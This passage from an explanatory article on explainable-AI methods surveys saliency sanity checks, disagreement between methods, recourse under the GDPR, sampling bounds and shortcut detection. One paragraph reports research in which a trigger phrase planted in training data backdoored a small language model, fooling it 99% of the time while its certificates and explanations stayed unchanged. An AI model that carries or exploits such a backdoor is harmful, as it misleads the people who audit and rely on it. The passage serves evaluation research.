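- SHAP scores are uninformative if the person knows only that the model is a decision tree of some depth. They become informative if the person knows a limit on the depth.
- Gradients are uninformative if the person knows only that the model is a smooth function. They become informative if the person also knows limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change.

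For any finite list of inputs other than the one explained, a sufficiently complex model can have exceptions in regions small enough to exclude them all. These exceptions can give the explanation any form without affecting the outputs on the list. The same argument applies to any finite number of explanations, so even a thousand of them wouldn't constrain those outputs.

Günther and colleagues found two kinds of explanation that are informative even for complex models. One is a rule that covers the input and has no counterexamples, such as "every applicant with an income above 50,000 and no debts gets the loan". The other is the closest input with a different output, which means that every closer input has the same output as the original. Both establish the model's output for a whole region of inputs, however complex the model is outside it. In practice, though, programs search for a nearby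 input with a different output and cannot guarantee that it is the closest.

The theorems do not rule out several uses. All the common attribution methods correctly describe a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and observe the output directly, without using attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model depends on ten given features, such as the pixels of a watermark. This test would raise no false alarms and would detect more than 90% of the models that do depend on them, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

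Günther and colleagues also accept explanations as a rough guide for exploring data or debugging, where a wrong hint does little harm. Their theorems concern what a person can rule out with certainty, and they leave arguments from probability to future work. Even if a heat map that highlights the metal tag proved nothing by itself, it would give the hospital staff a good reason to cover the tags on a hundred X-rays and run the model again.

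### Sanity checks for heat maps

Such a heat map, also called a saliency map, is useful only if it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some did not. They introduced two checks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and produced the map again. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

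Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that produces sharper pictures, failed. Its map of a bird hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because randomising the parameters scrambled which pixels counted for or against the output but left the bird recognisable. A map can therefore look sensible because the photograph is visible in it.

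Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures came from the choice of images. If a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so its map can resemble the trained network's even when the method has no fault. They built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. They still agree that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model, but they worry that the check, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to show which method is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, likewise treats the two checks as necessary but not sufficient.

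Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because they can find plausible features even in untrained language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders were often much the same for trained and random models.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different features as the most important, ranked features differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for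 or against the prediction. They did not mind differences in the numbers alone, since the methods use different scales. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing the loan and one in which it counted against refusing it.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. It was severe for a classifier of news articles, where most pairs of methods had the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On photographs, the result depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top patches, but the correlation between two gradient-based methods' pixel rankings was 0.001. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would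 rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, regard an explanation as a statistic, a short summary of a very complicated function. The mean and the median of the same incomes can be far apart without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Similarly, a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a SHAP score measures a share of the difference from a baseline. Bordt and colleagues complain that research papers scarcely discuss which human question a given score can help answer. Without knowing this, a user has no basis for choosing between two methods.

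Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and letting the developer control how much disagreement remains. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still miss the same thing. If two methods both gave scores of 0.5 and 0.5 in the lung and tag example, neither would distinguish AND from OR.

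When two features are correlated, such as salary and credit limit, equally accurate models may rely on either one, so a feature ranking that is right for one model will be wrong for another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. People who want to hide what a model does can also manipulate its explanations.

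### Contesting a decision

Many people who ask for an explanation have no interest in the model's future outputs. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. Or she may believe the refusal was a mistake and want the bank to reverse it.

European law gives her some help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to contest certain automated decisions, and the regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of that phrase in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, which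 Dun & Bradstreet had not adequately explained.

The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

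A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". If the bank has run the model on that altered application, the statement is true of the model. As a guide to getting the loan later, however, it covers only that one altered application. An applicant who earns 8,000 more next year but has also moved house has no guarantee of a different decision, and the bank may have retrained the model by then.

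It is also weak evidence that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems absurd, so she has good reason to think that the model makes errors somewhere near her case. But the error may concern people who ask for larger loans, and her own refusal may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this holds for counterfactuals and other common explanations too. They name three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards:

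- Other models with equally good support give a different answer for this applicant.
- The bank's record contains a false value, and correcting it changes the decision.
- Facts that the model didn't consider would overturn the decision.

An explanation can help with the second of these if it includes the data. Suppose a bank has recorded an applicant's income as 30,000 when it is 40,000, and the model would have approved her at 35,000. If the bank tells her only that she needed 5,000 more, she may look for a better-paid job. If it tells her that the model used an income of 30,000, she can see the mistake and send a payslip. The Court's requirement to disclose which data the company used may therefore help her more than the counterfactual.

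Huang and Grote (2026) also find, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. An applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her could submit the same application with a different postcode. If the answer changes, she knows that the postcode made a difference in her case, and she can ask the bank to justify that.

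## How far do a few explained cases speak for unseen inputs?

A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation only of her own case, but a hospital that plans to rely on a classifier has to draw conclusions about future patients from the few explanations its staff have time to read. To choose those explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which runs LIME on a collection of inputs and picks a small, varied set for a person to read. They developed it for text and left images for later.

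SP-LIME starts with a table W, the explanation matrix, which has a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of LIME's score for word j in document i, whether the word counts for or against the output. It is 0 if the explanation leaves the word out. The importance of a word grows with its column total:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

SP-LIME picks a set of documents small enough for a person to read, aiming for the highest coverage. A set's coverage is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of its documents' explanations. No known method finds the best set quickly in every case, so SP-LIME adds one document at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage most. This guarantees at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage.

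In the following invented example, a classifier sorts posts about religion, all the scores are 0 or 1, and the reader has time to read two documents.

| Document | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "church" | A contributor's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 |

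SP-LIME picks document 2 first, with a coverage of 4.56. Document 1 would then add nothing, document 5 would add 1, and documents 3 and 4 would each add 1.41, so SP-LIME picks one of those two next. The reader sees four of the five words but does not learn that the classifier also uses a contributor's name. A varied selection shows more of the features a model uses than a repetitive one, but it tends to leave out rare ones.

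### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether a selection of explained cases helps people choose a model. They trained two classifiers to tell internet discussion group posts about Christianity from those about atheism. Before training the second, they removed many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. They tested both classifiers on 819 web pages about each subject.

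| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would have chosen the first classifier, which did little better than guessing on the web pages.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six documents, with up to six words per explanation, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers ran four versions with 100 people each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the output changes, and the documents were either selected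 at random or chosen for variety. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with varied documents than with random ones, and better with LIME than with the simpler method.

This is evidence that a few explanations can help where a held-out score misleads. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes made on the same collection of posts, without explanations, and did not notice the collection's problems. But the conditions were favourable. The first classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". LIME could display this shortcut because it consisted of words, and people needed no special knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. The word was also common, appearing in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were about atheism. Even so, six random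 posts would all lack it about 23% of the time (0.78⁶).

The participants also had an easier task than a hospital does, because they only had to choose between two classifiers. The better one still misclassified 31% of the web pages, and its explanations did not show that error rate.

A second test replaced the human reader with a computer program. The researchers added ten artificial words to a set of product reviews. In the training and held-out data, each word was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the new data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers that scored within 0.1 percentage points of each other on held-out data but at least 5 points apart on the new data. The program processed a few explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those words. Its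 choices were best when LIME produced the explanations and the explained cases were selected for variety. However, the program could identify every artificial word, so the test measured only whether the explanations displayed a shortcut, not whether a person would recognise it as one.

### What a run of good explanations establishes

A selection made for variety cannot show how common bad reasons are, because it is not a random sample. Suppose instead that the hospital staff draw n X-rays at random, read an explanation of each, and find every one acceptable. If the true share of bad explanations were p, the chance of n good ones in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p:

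(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% upper bound, which means that if the true rate of bad cases were higher, n good cases in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. For six cases, as in the newsgroup test, the exact formula gives 39%. Even a bound of 0.1% allows up to 100 bad cases among 100,000 patients.

The calculation assumes that the explanations are correct. If the method reveals a bad reason in only one in ten of the cases that have one, a true rate of 10% looks like 1%, and the bound for 300 good cases rises from 1% to 10%. If the method can never reveal the bad reason, there is no bound. LIME, for example, would never reveal the tag reader's possible second rule for overexposed images, however many X-rays the staff examined.

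The new inputs must also come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose that the tag reader has that rule, and that only one image in 5,000 at the first hospital is overexposed. Even with a perfect explanation method, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no such image 55% of the time. The staff would then correctly report a bound of 0.1%, but that bound would not hold at a hospital whose old machine overexposes 40% of its images.

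The bound also covers only the classifier's reasons, and a classifier can base its output on the lungs and still be wrong. If the staff have reliable diagnoses for 300 random patients and the classifier gets them all right, the same formula limits its error rate for that source to 1%, without explanations.

Among inputs from one source, the most common explanations tend to recur. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explained image classifiers in terms of concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". They erased concepts from a network's activations to find the smallest sets that were enough to preserve the output, or whose removal changed it. They then took images that a model had treated alike, such as cats it had classified correctly, split them at random into two groups, and compared the most frequent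 explanations in each. In most cases, these explanations were stable across the two groups. In most of the image sets they studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, although many other explanations applied to only a few images each.

Both groups came from the same dataset, so the study did not test a distribution shift. Canizales and colleagues also sorted the images using the correct labels, which are not available for a new patient. An explanation that recurs reliably may still describe a shortcut. For some pictures of ships, for example, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the output "ship".

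### When every case is misleading

Many scientists go beyond a few cases and average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a whole dataset. If the average is close to zero, they conclude that the model doesn't need the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proved that this inference can fail even if the score is exactly zero for every input the data source can produce.

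In an invented example of this, a hospital has four wards and four scanners. Each ward uses only two of the scanners, and the eight ward-scanner pairs that occur are equally common. The table gives a model's risk score for all 16 possible pairs, with brackets around those that never occur.

| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 | Scanner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | −1 | −1 | (3) | (3) |
| Ward B | (−3) | 1 | 1 | (−3) |
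| Ward C | (3) | (3) | −1 | −1 |
| Ward D | 1 | (−3) | (−3) | 1 |

For real patients, the ward alone determines the output, which is −1 in wards A and C and 1 in wards B and D. The average output over all patients is 0. For a patient from ward A and scanner 1, if SHAP fills in the ward first, it averages over all four scanners, including the two that ward A never uses, and the average rises from 0 to 1. If it fills in the scanner first, the average stays at 0, and adding the ward then lowers it to −1. The ward's SHAP score is the mean of +1 and −1, which is 0. The ward also scores 0 for every other real patient, and SHAP attributes the whole output to the scanner.

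The scores are correct Shapley values, but they depend on outputs for patients who don't exist. As a simple remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores. The shuffled data include pairs such as ward A with scanner 3, where the ward's score is 2. They prove that if a feature's average score over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has little effect on the outputs. Their counterexample, like this one, is a model built to mislead, and they do not estimate how often ordinary training produces such models. Still, the counterexample shows that examining more cases from the same source won't always correct a misleading explanation.

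### The cost of checking explanations

People who receive explanations sometimes have reason to doubt them, for example when a company explains its decisions but keeps its model secret. Applicants could pool their decisions and explanations to check whether the two match, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the number of cases they would need.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around the case together with a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's outputs there. Testing the rule requires other cases that fall inside the region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all cases, the total number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. They give a procedure that succeeds with about that many, and prove that every procedure needs nearly as many for some models and explanations.

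In data with many features, the regions can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any linear rule that explains a point on the outer sphere within a ball, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most a share 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that share is at most one case in 19,683. With 50 features, it is at most about one in 2 × 10²³, so no group of applicants would contain a second case to test.

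A hospital with its own classifier can avoid this problem by running the model on altered copies of an X-ray. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect more access to help auditors in the same way. Their results don't cover SHAP, which doesn't define the region where an explanation applies. They also consider passing the check only a minimum requirement, since an explanation that matches the model locally can mislead in other ways.

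The size of the region also determines how far an explanation extends to other people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the linear rule implied by an image's heat map to work for almost no other natural image. So if 300 heat maps all highlight a metal tag, the conclusion that the classifier relies on tags is a hypothesis the staff formed by comparing the maps, and no single map contains it. Rules for data in tables can apply to more cases. "Income above 50,000 and no debts" may apply to thousands of applicants, and each new one is a test of the rule. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, reached a similar conclusion by checking whether cases with the same explanation get the same output. This check requires more cases as the number of different explanations grows, and if there are too many explanations, nobody can verify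 them.

One alternative is to explain the whole model instead of individual cases. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that this is not always harder for an exact kind of explanation called a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason for one output is a set of features that guarantees it, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a patient has a cloudy lung and a metal tag. If the model requires both signs, the only sufficient reason is the pair. If either sign is enough, each is a sufficient reason by itself. Sufficient reasons can therefore distinguish these two rules, although SHAP gave them the same scores.

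A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient for every possible input. For both rules, it is the pair of lung and tag. Bassan and colleagues compared how hard it is to find the smallest set of each kind:

| Type of model | Smallest set for one output | Smallest set for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | hard |
| Decision tree | hard | fast |
| Neural network | harder still | hard |

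"Hard" means that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method is fast in every case. A single output can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons to search through, but a model has only one minimal global set. The global set is also less informative, because it lists every feature the model ever uses but doesn't show how the model combines them. For an image classifier, the set may include nearly every pixel.

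Even so, such a list has an advantage over any sample of explained cases because it holds for every input, however unfamiliar. If a proof shows that a hiring model never uses an applicant's sex, that remains true under any distribution shift, although other features may still stand in for sex. For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues point out that existing verification programs could find the list with one check per feature, but each check may take too long.

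### Guarantees for predictions and guarantees for reasons

Most guarantees that developers can offer concern a model's outputs. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that no such guarantee, however strong, can establish that a model decides for good reasons. Their proof compares two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input, which is zero in all the test data. The reliable model gives this input no weight, and the compromised model gives it a large one. Since any weight times zero is zero, both models produce the same outputs on the test data and score the same on every measure of accuracy or confidence. If the input stops being zero in use, the compromised model can fail. In a synthetic demonstration, making the input nonzero cut that model's accuracy from 82% to 41%.

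The proof is sound, and a weaker version holds if the input is close to zero in the test data. It formalizes the familiar problem that test data do not constrain what a model does outside them. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that developers should certify explanations as well as predictions. Whether this would help depends on what counts as an explanation. In the proof, an explanation is a reading of the model's weights, and anyone who reads them will notice a large weight on an input that is always zero in the test data. But an attribution that measures each input's contribution to a test output would score this input zero.

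Shakhovska and colleagues confirmed this difficulty in their own experiment with a language model. They trained a small model to predict which messages on the Telegram app would be widely forwarded, and planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages of one class. When a fifth of that class contained the phrase, adding it to other messages fooled the model 99% of the time. The model's guarantee on clean messages still held, and its explanations, which they had also computed on clean messages, did not change. They report this as a limit of their method.

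They got a better result with a simpler, linear classifier whose weights they could read in full. As they planted the phrase in more messages, the weights drifted further from the original model's, in step with the attack's success. But the drift reached only 0.18, below their certificate's limit of 0.20, so the certificate would not have stopped the attack. Their "explanation fidelity" also measures how closely a model's weights resemble those of a trusted reference model, rather than faithfulness in the usual sense, so a perfectly accurate account of a compromised model gets a low score.

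They further conclude that a buyer without access to a model's internals cannot certify it against this kind of failure before use. That holds only if the buyer tests the model solely on ordinary data. A buyer who can submit any values could set the unused input to 1 and see the output change, but would have to think of trying it.

### What has to stay the same

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that no number of observed cases proves anything about an unobserved one, unless we assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Experience cannot justify that assumption without already relying on it. This is the problem of induction, and it applies to both accuracy scores and explanations.

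In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman added that new cases always resemble old ones in some respects and differ in others, so we also have to know which respects matter. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. The hospital's data have a similar ambiguity. Most of its diseased patients have both cloudy lungs and a tag, and the two signs lead to different predictions only for patients who have one without the other.

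People reject "grue" partly because "green" is the simpler regularity, and explanations of models need a similar assumption about simplicity. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all its inputs only if it is already simple. They suggest that developers accompany explanations with information about the model's robustness, such as how quickly its output can change as the input changes.

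An explanation can support an extrapolation to new inputs by identifying the features the model relies on. If the hospital staff learn that the classifier relies on the tag, they can call the second hospital and ask whether it uses tags. If it relies on the lungs, they can ask doctors there which other illnesses cloud the lungs.

But "it goes by the lungs" is a generalisation from the cases examined, and it may not hold for overexposed images or children. A classifier whose parameters stay fixed will follow the same rule next year, on any patient, whereas Hume argued that we cannot justify assuming such regularity in nature. The staff can therefore test the classifier before any patient depends on it, by overexposing an image on purpose, borrowing scans from a children's ward or pasting in a tag. For some models, they can even prove that a feature never affects the output.

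Experiments on a classifier may establish that it will label a child with cloudy lungs "diseased", but finding out how often that label is right requires examining children.

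## Can explanations reveal a bias that nobody suspected?

Pasting a tag into an X-ray is a good test of whether a classifier relies on tags, but only someone who already suspects tags would run it. Explanations would be most useful if they pointed to a bias that nobody had thought of. Researchers have reported several cases where explanations seemed to do this, but controlled tests have been less encouraging.

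The best-known case is a classifier of wolves and huskies. LIME's developers made it unreliable on purpose by training it on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to output "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow or had a light background at the bottom. The developers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of these predictions.

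| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, although some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time. But the snow shortcut was not well hidden, since both mistakes pointed to it and 12 students had thought of it without any explanation.

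### Shortcuts that heat maps uncovered

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a more surprising case. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around him. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The researchers explained them using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer until every pixel has a share.

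The heat maps for one classifier, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Those for the other, which used an older design, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Removing the tag made the "horse" output much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

Finding a shortcut this way depends on somebody looking at the right heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heat map for every picture in a class and groups similar maps together. A person can then look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of maps, each highlighting a different feature: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding scenery; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide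 pictures.

The result for aeroplanes was more impressive, because the researchers already knew about the tag from individual heat maps. The deep network accepted only square images, so the software added padding around other pictures. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. SpRAy grouped these pictures together, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, although a person still had to work out what the pictures in the group had in common.

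DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined the kind of networks that other researchers had reported could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had reasons to suspect the networks before they computed any heat maps. The positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so the networks could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. The networks also lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

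The heat maps made this general suspicion more specific. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, arrows drawn on the images, and the letters marking the left or right side of the body. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between positive and negative images, the networks' outputs changed significantly more than after swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

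### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Some models learn from images without labels for any particular task, and developers later build many classifiers on top of them. A shortcut in the underlying model can affect all of these classifiers. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for such shortcuts with a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. With this method, researchers don't have to suspect a particular shortcut or choose a task first.

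PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on this model had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but in the more varied of its two image sources, it labelled 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it. CLIP, a general-purpose model, matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell only from 85.0% to 80.5%.

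Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple detector of factory defects. Ordinary heat maps would have been fairly reassuring, because they mostly highlighted the defects, with some unexplained contributions from the background. The detector's shortcut became clear only when the researchers expressed the explanation in terms of coarse and fine detail as well as pixels, and found that the background contributions came mainly from very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, this detail disappeared and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

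### Tests with planted shortcuts

Reports of shortcuts that explanations revealed can't show how many others they missed. To estimate that, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such models for *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. The tasks were judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis and recognising dog breeds. To create each shortcut, the researchers gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

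They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its output to that class more than 85% of the time. A sound model was one for which this happened less than 10% of the time with any of the three shortcuts. They then compared the two models' heat maps using three measures:

- Known shortcut detection uses a faulty model and an image that contains the shortcut. It compares the heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut, so a high value is good.
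- Cause for concern uses an image without the shortcut and compares the faulty model's heat map with the sound model's. A high value is bad, because somebody who sees only such images would find nothing odd about the faulty model.
- False alarm makes the same comparison on an image that contains the shortcut. A high value is bad here too, because the sound model would seem to rely on a shortcut that it ignores.

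All three use an index of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many slightly noisy copies of an image.

| Measure | Shortcut | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut detection | tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
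| Cause for concern | tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | tag | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| Known shortcut detection | blur | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | blur | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | blur | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The methods were fairly good at highlighting a tag when an image contained one, but poor at highlighting a blur. They also tended to highlight tags that the model did not rely on. On tagged images, even the sound model's heat maps had a similarity score of 0.46 to 0.61 when compared with the ideal heat map for a faulty model.

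The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but for most of the methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar. That difference would be of little use to an engineer who has no sound copy of the model for comparison. Two sound models with different random seeds might also produce different maps.

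They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied images of tags or stripes, TCAV showed that the faulty models relied on them, but it did poorly with blur. When they tested only the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine, a statistical test found no difference between the faulty and sound models. TCAV can thus confirm a bias only if someone already suspects it.

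Shortcuts like blur also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each test a set of images for one named shortcut. The programs detected that sharpness and contrast could distinguish positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. They detected no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

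### Why an image without the shortcut looks normal

Suppose the hospital's classifier looks at the lungs but also adds a large bonus for a tag:

score = L + 3T

L is 1 if the lung is cloudy and 0 if it is clear, and T is 1 if there is a tag and 0 if not. The output is "diseased" if the score is at least 1. A sound classifier would use only L.

| Patient | Faulty model's SHAP scores | Sound model's SHAP scores |
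|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lung, no tag | lung 1, tag 0 | lung 1, tag 0 |
| Cloudy lung, tag | lung 1, tag 3 | lung 1, tag 0 |
| Clear lung, tag | lung 0, tag 3 | lung 0, tag 0 |

If a patient's image has no tag, the two explanations are identical and both are faithful, because no tag contributed to the faulty model's output. Neither LIME nor the gradient would reveal the problem, because LIME never adds a tag and the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, which cannot turn an empty corner into a tag.

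Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants to confirm that a model uses a shortcut to choose images that contain it and explain the model's output for the class associated with it. This is easy if the shortcut is common in the available images. But if the second hospital checks the classifier on its own patients, none of whom have tags, every heat map will look normal. A person who could read the whole formula would notice the 3 next to the tag, much as doctors noticed that a readable pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

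### What people did with the explanations

A heat map that shows a shortcut helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It learned the backgrounds so well that it could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animals. The heat maps correctly highlighted the background.

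They then asked 54 people to imagine testing dog-breed classifiers for a company that sold them. Participants saw pictures, the model's outputs and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Across the three types of heat map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected other kinds of faulty model more firmly, mainly because those models' outputs were wrong.

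The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, a list of the training images that most influenced the output, or no explanation. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
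|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

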